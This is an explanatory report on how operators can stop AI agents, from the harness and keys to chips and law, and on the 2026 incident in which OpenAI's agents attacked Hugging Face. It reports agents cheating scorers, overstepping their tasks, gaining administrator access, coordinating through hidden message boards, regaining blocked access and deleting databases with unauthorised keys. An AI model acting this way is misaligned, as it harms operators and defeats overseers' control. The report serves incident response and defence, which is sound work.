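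Control Room also fails closed. If an error or an attacker takes it down, the engines deny all inference requests until it is working again, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. An agent therefore gains nothing by disabling it. But a fault in this one service can halt all of the company's research inference, including work that nobody is worried about.

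Failing closed protects against a Control Room that doesn't respond, but not against one that wrongly grants permission, so the people running such a system have to protect its records and list of authorised users separately. The danger is real, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models in the July incident compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure.

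### What Control Room leaves running

Control Room covers research only. The models that customers use run on separate infrastructure, which Raj reports is more centralised and already has systems for taking down a deployment. The manufacturer couldn't use Control Room to stop its invoice agent, even if the agent ran on an OpenAI model. It would have to cancel its own key or ask OpenAI to suspend the account.

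CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent results on how the system performs under different conditions. The 35-second figure is therefore OpenAI's own. The company also has not published how often it has used Control Room to end jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms. The 35 seconds are counted from when the stop order arrives, so they exclude the time a monitor takes to notice a problem and the time people take to decide.

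CIOL also notes that the research process itself may continue after the block. This matters most when an agent has written and started its own program. Suppose the invoice agent writes a short script that pays each of 300 suppliers. The script runs without the model, so if the provider cuts off inference after the tenth payment, the script can still make the other 290.

Blocking access to one company's models won't stop an agent that can call another company's. The operator needs a list of every model its agents and their sub-agents can call, and a way to block each one.

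### Pausing or ending the harness

The harness is the easiest point for the operator to control, and it allows the most careful stop. Because it tracks the request in progress, it can finish the open supplier record and refuse the next request. It can also save the agent's notes, which investigators will want.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model trained for long tasks after limited internal use revealed failures that earlier evaluations had missed. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the agent's whole sequence of actions for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

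A false alarm does little harm if it only pauses the agent. If the user is asleep, the session waits. The main risk is that the user restarts the agent too readily, since they may want the task finished and have little idea why the monitor raised the alarm. For an agent with payment rights, the operator could require a second person to approve the restart.

Ending the harness process takes seconds, but the process may not stay stopped. Cloud software often restarts a program that has crashed, because a crash is normally a fault. A responder who ends only the process may find a new one running a minute later, with the notes the old one saved. To prevent this, the responder has to set the number of copies that should run to zero. Perez points out that someone or something can also start the program again on another server, so responders need to know who has permission to do that.

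### Keys, tools and connections

Cancelling a key works against an agent wherever it is running, so it is useful when nobody can find the machine. How quickly it works depends on the service that accepts the key. Some services check with the issuer at every request, so cancellation takes effect at once. Others accept a signed token with a built-in expiry time and check only the signature and that time, so a cancelled token keeps working until it expires. If the issuer cancels a one-hour token just after issuing it, an agent that makes ten requests a minute can make about 600 more.

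Tokens that expire sooner reduce that number. With a five-minute token, the agent could make at most 50 more requests, but the harness has to fetch a new token 12 times an hour, and an outage at the issuer will stop legitimate work within minutes. These drawbacks are probably acceptable for an agent that makes payments, but may not be for one that only reads a public price list.

Cancelling one key leaves any others in place. If the agent used its key to create a second account, that account has its own credentials. The issuer should therefore record which credentials came from which, so that it can cancel all related credentials together.

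Blocking a tool is more selective. The operator can refuse payment requests while still letting the agent read invoices. Perez warns that the harness may retry, substitute another tool or take the task through another channel. For example, an agent that has lost its payment tool might still be able to reach the bank's website through a browser, so a responder should block payments themselves as well as every tool that can make them.

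A network block stops the agent's machine from contacting anything outside a short list of addresses, or anything at all. New connections fail at once, but some firewalls let existing ones continue unless the responder closes them too. The agent can also keep working on whatever it can still reach inside the network, which for an invoice agent may include the entire accounting system.

The hospital in the earlier example can act only at this point and on its own accounts. It can block the address that the intruder's requests come from, but this may also cut off other users of the same cloud host. Perez cites a proposal by Alan Chan and colleagues that would make this easier by giving agents their own channels, which a provider could shut down without affecting the ones people use. This would help against agents whose operators follow the rules, but an agent that has gained access to an employee's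 account would appear on the human channel.

### Products that promise a stop

The Indian Express reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike have developed kill switches and other engineering measures to give people more control over advanced AI. Such products intervene at different points, so two products marketed as stopping an agent may leave quite different things running.

A gateway sits between the harness and the tools, checks each request and can refuse it. It lets the operator block many agents from one place and keeps a record of what they tried to do. But it covers only the requests that pass through it, so it can't block a tool that the agent reaches directly. It also can't stop a script that is already running inside another system or reverse a payment that it has already let through.

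Operators can limit an agent's permissions to its task in advance. The manufacturer might let the agent pay only the 300 suppliers on file, up to €10,000 each, until six o'clock. The permissions then lapse even if nobody has noticed anything wrong. Before then, the agent could still make 20 wrong payments of €9,900, or €198,000 in total, so a cap on the day's total would help.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes a standard catalogue of software risks, ranks "excessive agency" among the leading risks of applications built on language models. It recommends narrow permissions and human approval before consequential actions. As Perez points out, these measures do not halt a system that is already running, but narrow permissions leave a responder with fewer things to stop, and an approval step can hold a harmful action before it takes effect.

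Buyers will find it hard to compare products from public information. Perez cites a 2025 review of 30 deployed agent systems, in which 25 disclosed no internal safety results and most developers published almost nothing about stop features. It would be useful to ask any vendor how they would roll a system back or turn off its features, and how long each takes to reach all endpoints. Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard, as Perez describes it, calls for developers to state this. It doesn't require them to build a means of interruption.

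A buyer should also ask what happens if the product itself fails. A gateway that lets requests through when it crashes avoids interrupting the business, but leaves the agent unsupervised when something has gone wrong. One that fails closed blocks the agent's requests, which interrupts the business. Failing closed is clearly better for the invoice agent, because late payments are easier to repair than wrong ones. For a hospital agent that passes on urgent test results, the gateway should fail closed only if a person can take over.

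### The channel between agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared repository of software components that they were supposed to read but not modify. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The repository's owner could have ended the exchange by blocking changes to the repository or taking it offline.

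Agents can communicate through almost any place where one can write and another can read, including places not intended for messaging, such as a store of software components, a shared folder, a comment field or a file name. An operator preparing for an incident should therefore list every place its agents can write to, whatever its purpose, and make sure that someone can switch each one to read-only.

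Closing the channel between agents stops further coordination. Each agent still has its own inference, its own tools and whatever it has learned from the others, so responders can't assume that this has stopped the agents themselves.

### Machines, chips and power

A host can halt every program on a machine without understanding any of them. It can usually suspend a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on shared hardware) and keep the contents of its memory, which switching it off would erase. Perez notes that cutting the electricity can corrupt the logs that investigators need and does not reverse messages or payments that have already left the machine. Other customers may also depend on the same equipment.

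Switching off the machine that runs the harness leaves the model available to everyone else who calls it. If the model's servers are switched off instead, all their users are interrupted, but the harness and any tool requests it has already sent keep running.

Some researchers want to build the stop into the chips. In 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed that a security module on each chip should require a periodically renewed licence key. James Petrie and Aarne later proposed that the manufacturer or a regulator give the authorisation. The chip would stop if a renewal failed to arrive, as with the ten-minute renewals for the invoice agent's harness. In a 2025 speech, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, also called for real-time kill switches in AI clusters, according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*. He objected that current safety software assumes people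 can rely on the hardware and always pull the plug. These are all proposals, and the speech doesn't show that anyone has built such a switch.

Periodic licences would be slow in an emergency. If a chip needs a new key every week, an authority that decides to withhold it at a random moment waits three and a half days on average, and up to seven, before the chip stops. Daily renewal would cut the average to 12 hours. That may be useful against a stolen model that runs for months, but it is far too slow for an agent making payments. Withholding the key would also stop everything running on the chip, because the chip can't distinguish one customer's agent from another's. As Perez notes, the result depends on who decides whether to renew and on what evidence.

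Perez surveyed 40 instruments and found no law in force that covers halting an agent through its servers, chips or power supply. Export controls on chips govern who may acquire them but don't regulate what the chips run. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act lists four measures: stopping inference, ending access, suspending an identified pattern of use and shutting the system down. It would also require companies to preserve the weights and monitoring records when they carry out an ordered stop. The Act doesn't cover servers, chips or power either, and it sets no sequence for applying its measures.

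Under the EU AI Act, the duty to act may fall on a company that can't stop the model. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or modifies it substantially, becomes the system's legal provider. The company that trained the model, and may still run it, must then give the new provider the information and technical access needed to show that the system complies with the rules, but these duties don't require it to help with an emergency stop. Firms that resell agents should write that obligation into their contracts.

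Perez would let the responsible agency order compute providers, model hosts and gateways to interrupt a specified activity when serious harm is imminent. Each order would give reasons, limit the disruption to other users and expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. The parties would also have to agree on a plan before deployment, since none of them controls every point where the agent could be cut off.

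### How many actions each delay allows

An agent that takes *r* actions a minute will take

*N* = *r* × (*a* + *d* + *s*)

actions before it stops, where *a* is the time from the start of the unwanted activity to the alert, *d* is the time from the alert to the stop order, and *s* is the time the stop takes to work. Only *s* appears in the description of a product such as Control Room.

Suppose an agent in a training run starts doing something it shouldn't, at 10 actions a minute. The alert comes after 15 minutes, and the staff need another two and a half hours to stop the run. By then the agent has been acting for 165 minutes and has taken 1,650 actions. If the monitor had automatically sent a stop order to a system with a 35-second limit for carrying it out, the agent would have stopped after 15 minutes and 35 seconds, having taken about 156 actions. The table adds other cases, including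 one based on OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts.

| How the stop happens | Time from start to stop | Actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| Staff stop the run 150 minutes after the alert | 165 min | 1,650 |
| Staff use the full 30 minutes, then a 35-second block | 45 min 35 s | 456 |
| Automatic order at the alert, then a 35-second block | 15 min 35 s | 156 |
| Automatic order at the alert, with no delay in the block | 15 min | 150 |
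| Alert after one minute, automatic order, 35-second block | 1 min 35 s | 16 |

Most of the reduction in the agent's actions comes from removing the wait for a decision. Cutting the 35 seconds to zero prevents only six more actions. Once the order is automatic, nearly all the remaining actions happen before the alert, so the operator should focus on faster detection.

The calculation depends on when the two and a half hours began. If they began with the activity rather than the alert, the agent would have taken 1,500 actions. Companies that publish response times should give the times of the first unwanted action, the alert, the order and the last action, so that others can work out which step was slow. The number of actions is also a crude measure of harm, because 1,000 searches may matter less than one deleted database.

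Since most alerts may be false, an automatic order to end the run at every alert would destroy a great deal of good work. Control Room can pause jobs as well as stop them, so an operator with a similar system could pause the run at every serious alert and let a person decide whether to end it.

Six actions can still be too many if the monitor gives only a short warning. Perez cites a study by Aditya Dhodapkar and Farhaan Pishori in which a simple monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. At 10 actions a minute, that is about 22 seconds of warning. A block that took the full 35 seconds would come too late, even if the order went out as soon as the monitor raised the alarm.

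The operator can build in a delay before actions that nobody can reverse. If the harness holds each payment for 20 minutes before sending it to the bank, an automatic stop after 15 minutes and 35 seconds comes before the first wrong payment leaves. The order that blocks inference also has to freeze the held payments, because the harness would otherwise keep releasing them.

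## Choosing which measures to take first

When an alert arrives about the invoice agent, the manufacturer can examine the agent's actions more closely, block its payments, or have the host switch off its machine. The first measure determines how much harm continues in the meantime, and it can make later steps harder. For instance, switching off the machine may erase the only complete list of the sub-agents the agent has started.

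### From closer watching to termination

An operator should be able to pause, redirect or stop an agent at any point and undo its actions, using controls the agent can't alter. For the invoice agent, the available measures might look like this.

| Measure | What the manufacturer does | What happens to legitimate work | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | Has a person read each action as it happens | It continues | Stop watching |
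| Throttle | Allows one payment every ten minutes | It slows down | Lift the limit |
| Pause | Has the harness hold the agent's next request | It waits | Resume the run |
| Remove one permission | Blocks payments but allows reading and drafting | Payments wait | Restore the permission |
| Isolate | Cuts the machine's connections | Everything on the machine loses contact | Reconnect and check what failed |
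| Terminate | Ends the run and cancels its keys | Unsaved work is lost | Start a new run with new keys |

Throttling can gain a lot of time. An agent that orders a payment every five seconds would make 360 in half an hour, but throttling could limit it to three. Throttling does little good if one payment can empty the account.

How severe each measure is depends on the agent's task, and the mildest one that would work isn't always the best. Pausing a hospital agent that passes on urgent test results could do more harm than cutting its access to the internet. Regulators of self-driving technology have used both severe and mild measures. As Perez recounts, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless taxis after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. When the federal regulator recalled two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature, the cars stayed on the road and received a software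 update that added driver alerts and restrictions.

The operator should set the thresholds for each measure, because it knows what a wrong or missed payment would cost. The model's developer can't know that €9,000 to a new payee is unusual for this manufacturer. The developer should build the means of intervention outside the model's control, and whoever controls the machines and accounts should be ready to undo what the agent has done there. Thresholds work best when they refer to things responders can see. The manufacturer might block payments after three transfers to a new payee within ten minutes, and isolate the machine if anything uses a decoy password.

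Sahoo's scheme limits an agent to reversible actions when the control score described earlier falls to 0.6. Below 0.4, a military agent needs explicit authorisation for each action, and below 0.2 it takes no autonomous action and follows a predefined safe behaviour. In Sahoo's invented drone mission, the restriction to reversible actions lasts about five minutes, and the drones are back to normal 22 minutes after an enemy feeds them false data. These timings illustrate how the scheme is meant to work, but they aren't evidence that it would work.

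Sahoo also proposes an "irreversibility budget". Each action receives a score from 0 to 1 for how hard it is to undo, and the agent must pause for a person's approval once the running total reaches a limit. This could catch an agent that does damage through many small steps, none of which would trigger an alert. But each drone in the example has a budget of 5, so an agent could take an action with the maximum score, use only a fifth of its budget, and carry on. An operator that adopts such a budget therefore needs a separate rule that pauses the agent before any irreversible action.

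### What a safe state requires

A stopped agent is in a safe state if its activity has ceased and the systems it was handling are not left in danger. The second condition can be difficult to meet, as older machines show.

An escalator can stop at any point, but only the emergency button stops it immediately, and that can injure riders. Perez explains that in an ordinary stop, the escalator slows gradually so that riders keep their balance.

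A chemical plant has to shut down in a set order because the material may be hot, under pressure or partway through a reaction, so engineers work out the sequence in advance. When a sensor reading crosses a threshold, control equipment closes valves to bring the plant to a defined state. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also moves the process towards that state, so the plant can become safe even if the control system fails.

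Where a train should stop depends on its surroundings. On current carriages, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations the train keeps going, and the driver decides whether to stop or continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. Passengers need to know that someone has responded. At Holland Park in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage, passengers pulled the alarm and, seeing no response, about 13 climbed out onto the track. Railways also have to protect the trains behind a stopped one. An 1898 rule book required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rail as a warning.

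An agent that only reads public price lists can be stopped safely at any moment, but the invoice agent may be halfway through a transaction. A database can group several changes and discard them all if one fails, but this usually works only within a single system. If the agent has changed a supplier's account number in the accounting system but not at the bank, a responder has to reach a safe state by finishing or reversing the change so that the two records agree.

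Other services may depend on the agent. If a hospital stops the agent that passes on test results, it needs to tell the wards at once and give a person the list of results still waiting to be passed on, because patients aren't safe until someone has that list.

If an agent controls a vehicle or other machine, cutting off inference may leave the machine following its last command or blocking an emergency exit. A separate controller on the machine should take over and bring it to a stop somewhere harmless. Similarly, the order that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 let aircraft already in the air complete their next planned landing but barred new takeoffs. An operator can usually do the same with agents by letting work in progress finish and blocking new work. The exception is work that would cause harm if completed, such as a fraudulent payment.

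A safe state also has to last. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes set to hold it without the air brakes. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. That left no locomotive running to supply the air brakes, and the train rolled into the town, where the derailment and fire killed 47 people. A responder can make a similar mistake by switching off an agent's machine when that machine also runs the program that blocks the agent's payments. A script that the agent started elsewhere might then be able to make payments.

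### Circuit breakers and escalation

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes two approaches to containment. One is the circuit breaker, an automatic measure that is set up in advance and designed to be reset quickly. For example, stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, electrical grids disconnect sections when their frequency becomes abnormal, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves its safe range. Circuit breakers are based on the assumption that the problem comes from things moving too quickly or being too closely linked, so breaking the link ends it.

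Agents could easily get into a feedback loop without any of them misbehaving. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent orders extra parts whenever delivery times lengthen, and its supplier's agent quotes longer delivery times whenever orders rise. Orders and quoted delivery times would keep pushing each other up. Suspending orders for an hour would break the loop, and staff could then correct the rule that caused it.

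Responders escalate deliberately, an idea Gruetzemacher takes from nuclear strategy, in which leaders move through increasingly severe steps, each needing authorisation at a higher level. Responders keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. This suits cases where the agent works against the response, because a block that lifts on a timer gives the agent a reason to wait.

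The framework mainly addresses catastrophes, and its upper levels involve shutting down networks or power supplies. Its lowest level covers measures within a single facility, where most operators will be working. The distinction is still useful at that level, and so is the requirement that a circuit breaker fail closed, as OpenAI's Control Room does. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for the most drastic shutdowns because a false alarm would be so destructive.

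The difficulty is knowing which kind of incident is under way. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the two kinds can overlap, but leaves detection and verification outside the framework's scope. These are the hardest parts for an operator who can't see the agent's aims.

### When the responder can't tell which case applies

If responders mistake an agent that is working against them for a runaway process, they restore its access too soon. The agent then resumes, and it may have learned how the block works. If any part of it kept running during the interruption, it may also have created another account or scheduled a job to restart itself.

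The opposite mistake is to keep a useful service shut while looking for a hidden purpose that doesn't exist. Investigators may never be able to prove there isn't one, so the shutdown can drag on. The harm can also continue after the service reopens. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court criticised the halt for treating every deepwater rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed. Perez notes that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, the number of drilling permits fell sharply, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

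A responder can reduce both risks by separating the decision to cut access from the decision to restore it. A block on an agent can work like a household circuit breaker, which cuts the power automatically but stays off until someone resets it. Someone should review the block within a fixed time, perhaps an hour, so that a false alarm on Friday evening doesn't keep the agent blocked until Monday. If nobody reviews it in that time, the block stays on and the alert goes to someone more senior.

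This arrangement is tolerable only if the block is narrow. For the invoice agent, good first steps would be to block payments at the bank, stop the agent from starting sub-agents or creating credentials, and copy its logs to a place it can't write to. These steps don't require the agent's cooperation, and they do little harm if the cause turns out to be a loop. As with a stop signal, the responder should have a broader block ready before taking them.

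What happens after the block gives some evidence about the cause. A runaway interaction should subside once the link is broken. If the payments reappear by another route, the agent may be evading the block, or it may be trying too hard to finish its task. The responder doesn't need to decide which, because the wider cut is the right response to both.

### Automatic and human decisions

PocketOS, an American company, makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, says a coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a staging environment, which developers use to test changes. According to ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds*, it encountered a mismatched credential and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. It used a key unrelated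 to its task. The latest backups were in the same volume, and the newest one PocketOS could recover was three months old. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion took a single request and caused a 30-hour outage.

This account comes from Crane, who blames both Cursor and Railway. If his timing is right, nobody could have read an alert and stopped the deletion, and even a block that worked within 35 seconds, like OpenAI's, would have been too late. Once the agent had sent the request, stopping the agent would have made no difference.

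A person could still have prevented the deletion if the host had asked for approval first. Crane complains that Railway didn't require anyone to type DELETE to confirm, but an agent can do that too, so the request for confirmation has to go to a person through a channel the agent can't use. A host could also keep deleted volumes for several days, which would give people time to notice a wrong deletion and reverse it.

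The case also illustrates the danger, described earlier, of cancelling only one key. When a credential didn't work, the PocketOS agent used another that it had found. An agent may do the same when a responder cancels one of its keys.

An agent that does damage in many steps leaves more chances to intervene. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A person who took two minutes to respond would have saved none of them, but an automatic block on deletions after 35 seconds would have saved about 31,000 if the agent deleted files at a steady rate.

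People may also fail to act even when they have enough time. Perez cites research showing that overseers tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong, and that their attention fades when they monitor a process that rarely needs them. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, yet they do so in only about 3% of such cases. Reminders may help, and they cost little. After the fatal escalator accident near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes, compared with more than 20 in the earlier accident, though two incidents are too few to show that the campaign was the reason.

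Automatic stops can also cause problems, especially in essential services. In the earlier example, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% raised 999 false alarms over 100,000 runs. If each one stopped a hospital's test-result service for ten minutes, the service would be down for more than 166 hours in total. People can also abuse a stop that is easy to trigger. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of passenger alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay. Attackers may also target the safety system itself. In 2017, investigators found malware designed to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, and they discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

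Michael Vallas, an executive at the security firm Goldilock Secure, argues that incident response based on successive reviews and approvals is too slow for agents. He wants software alerts to physically disconnect databases and backups immediately. This would help against an agent that deletes files one after another, but a single request like the one at PocketOS could finish before the alert arrived. His advice to protect backups with hardware that software commands can't override is more useful in that case, because it doesn't depend on anyone reacting in time. Vallas accepts that a company should disconnect its most important service only when waiting would do more damage than an hour or a day offline.

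It makes sense to automate measures that are narrow and easy to undo, such as suspending payments or deletions. A person should decide whether to shut down a service that others rely on, with the narrow block already in place while they decide. Irreversible actions should wait for approval. People will review those requests carefully only if there are few of them, so routine actions shouldn't need approval.

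### Stopping at once or preserving evidence

A responder who switches off a machine loses its working memory, which may hold the agent's current instructions, the keys it is using, and its list of sub-agents. Copying the memory first takes time.

Responders need some of this evidence immediately to finish stopping the agent. Without the list of sub-agents, for example, they may leave one running. They should look first in systems that the agent can't alter, such as the bank's list of orders, and wait until later to collect material that only explains the agent's behaviour.

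Responders can avoid much of the conflict between stopping the harm and making a copy by blocking the harmful action first. An agent that is sending €9,000 a minute will send another €27,000 during a three-minute copy unless its payment rights have already been revoked. The choice is easier still if the host can suspend the machine with its memory intact.

Stopping the agent still conflicts with preserving evidence when the agent is destroying records or moving to other machines. The responder then has to stop it and accept the loss of evidence. Letting an agent continue in order to learn what else it has access to is reasonable only if it can't affect anything outside a closed environment, and the responder should decide beforehand how long to watch.

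### A payments case, minute by minute

At 15:40 a monitor alerts the manufacturer's duty officer, who is working alone, that the invoice agent is paying an account that belongs to no known supplier. Since 15:21 the agent has ordered a €9,000 transfer every minute, staying below the €10,000 limit above which it must ask a person. The transfers alternate between instant payments, which settle within seconds, and payments that wait for a batch the bank sends at 16:00, which also contains 60 genuine supplier payments. By 15:40, ten transfers totalling €90,000 have settled and another ten are pending.

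The officer can suspend the agent's payment rights through the bank's website in one minute, but this doesn't withdraw orders already in the queue. The bank's fraud desk can block the whole account and hold those orders, which takes a ten-minute phone call. The host can suspend the agent's machine in 15 minutes, but that machine also runs the program that books lorries for the warehouse, and moving the program elsewhere takes three hours.

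The officer could begin with either the machine or the payments.

| Time | Machine first | Payments first |
|---|---|---|
| 15:40 | The officer calls the host | The officer opens the bank's website |
| 15:41 | The transfers continue | The agent loses its payment rights after transfer 21, and the officer calls the bank |
| 15:51 | The transfers continue | The bank blocks the account and holds the batch |
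| 15:55 | The host suspends the machine after transfer 35, and the officer calls the bank | The officer finishes cancelling the agent's other keys |
| 16:00 | The batch leaves with 17 wrong payments and 60 genuine ones | No payments leave |
| 16:05 | The bank blocks the account | Staff begin moving the lorry bookings to another machine |
| **Money paid out wrongly** | €315,000 | €99,000 |
| **Services interrupted** | Lorry bookings, for three hours | 60 supplier payments, until the next day |

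Starting with the payments saves €216,000 but delays payment to 60 suppliers by a day. Of the savings, €63,000 comes from preventing further instant transfers. The other €153,000 was in the batch, which stopping the agent did not affect.

The advantage remains even if the agent has a second payment key that the officer doesn't know about. The agent could then keep ordering transfers until the bank blocked the account at 15:51. Five more instant payments would settle, raising the loss to €144,000, still less than half the loss from starting with the machine.

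Starting with the payments leaves the agent running for about three more hours while staff move the lorry bookings. This delay is acceptable only while the agent does nothing else harmful. If it begins to alter supplier records or connect to other machines, the officer should ask the host to suspend the machine immediately and accept the interruption to the bookings. If a colleague were also on duty, one of them could call the host at 15:40 while the other dealt with the bank, but they would still have to decide whether the risk justified stopping the lorries.

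The alert might also be false. If the officer learns at 15:45 that the unfamiliar account is a supplier's new one, the officer can restore the agent's payment rights and cancel the call to the bank, and the suppliers will notice nothing.

The officer can only ask for the return of the money that has already settled. The bank can pass on the request, but the recipient may have moved the funds. Perez describes a similar difficulty when an agent sells off an investment portfolio, because unwinding completed trades is slow, costly and incomplete. The 20-minute hold described earlier would have prevented the loss if it had covered every transfer to a new payee. The transfer ordered at 15:21 would have been due to leave at 15:41, one minute after the alert, so an automatic freeze would have caught it.

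## Stopping groups of agents that work together

The officer in the payments case had to stop one agent. Suppose instead that the invoice agent has split the job of checking 300 supplier addresses among 12 sub-agents, and each sub-agent has started two scripts. The job now consists of 37 processes, and ending the main agent stops only one of them.

The other 36 may be hard to find. Some sub-agents may log in with their own keys. One may have passed part of its work to an agent at an address-checking company, and the manufacturer's records would show this only as a bill. The sub-agents may also share a file of unfinished jobs, and any agent that can read the file can take the next job. If sub-agents can start other agents, one may detect that the main agent is gone and start a replacement.

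In July 2026, responders at OpenAI and Hugging Face faced a much larger group of agents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and for several days neither company knew that both were dealing with the same agents.

### What Hugging Face saw

The agents first got data out of Hugging Face's production servers early on Saturday 11 July. Once they could run their own commands on one of those servers, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator access across several groups of machines, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

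Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company detected the intrusion with a language model that sorts security alerts. No single alert was decisive, but several together pointed to a break-in. Staff closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. By 13 July they had locked the agents out and asked Modal, a cloud provider, to shut them out of a customer's server that the agents were using as a base.

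None of this required knowing whose agents they were. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it still couldn't identify the model behind them.

Hugging Face's staff needed to know what the agents had touched. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or nearly three a minute. Staff used AI to analyse them and finished in hours what would usually take days. The commercial models they tried first refused to help because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on their own machines. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it.

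### How OpenAI found its own agents

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off its usual misuse filters. It meant to keep each agent isolated, but the agents exchanged messages through a shared repository of software components.

On 27 June a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents that were using the repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the repository, and the next day responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a new repository. The incident response leaders still didn't understand the significance of the message board, although on-call staff had identified it more than a week earlier. The evaluations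 resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. But stopping the June run would probably not have been enough, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI launched in July. The company would also have had to keep the evaluation closed until it understood how the agents were communicating.

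Accounts differ on whether OpenAI recognised its agents on 19 or 20 July, because it made a discovery on each day. On 19 July an alert led it to agents that were breaking into its own research systems. The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own investigation. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible during this exchange. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

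Containment took another nine days.

| Date | What OpenAI's responders did | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Traced the alert and let the run continue | The agents and their message board |
| 5–6 July | Took the repository offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it | Models that had trained while the first board existed |
| 19 July | Began stopping the active ExploitGym runs | An administrator account that an agent had created |
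| 20 July | Disabled 311 repositories used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts and blocked the evaluation from starting | Other work using the same family of models |
| 23 July | Reported that all work using those models had stopped, and locked the weights | One little-used version of the model |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference involving the main model and models derived from it | The same little-used version |
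| 29 July | Found that version and shut it down | Nothing further that OpenAI has reported |

On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stop. During that time, more than two and a half hours after the alert, the agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the company's own monitoring tool. A 30-minute limit like the one OpenAI adopted later could have prevented this.

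The administrator account remained for another seven hours after responders began stopping the runs. Agents that had no part in the original activity can use leftovers like this. Also on 19 July, agents running on a different model in a separate test found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the repository and used them to regain administrator access.

OpenAI says its expanded monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But the company improved its detection after studying this incident, so this is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch new kinds of behaviour.

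### What the agents did together

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces how the group formed, based on six days that two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent inside OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged the 70,000 messages and files mentioned earlier, and roughly 700 of those went on to take part in the attack. About 95% of those involved ran on one experimental model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

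Most of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and were looking for ways to cheat the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. Many recognised that this was outside their task, but that rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in.

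The group had leaders, but it didn't depend on any one of them. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger computing budget. This successor sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to the successor.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All 11 of the attack's main coordinators were gone by then. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect an outside cause. Losing the coordinators evidently weakened the group but didn't stop it. Activity fell sharply, but about a day later the remaining agents downloaded Hugging Face's source code, and a new coordinator became prominent.

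Agents also took over each other's work. In one case, an agent responsible for a shared file stopped replying, and a teammate waited, announced a countdown and then did the job itself. If a responder stops an agent, the rest of the group may take over its work, because a stopped agent looks to them like one that is slow to answer. Some agents also wrote scripts that sent information to the board after the agents had finished.

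Stopping a group of agents gradually can warn those still running. When Hugging Face cancelled a key that one agent was using, the agent posted a message telling the group that the key no longer worked.

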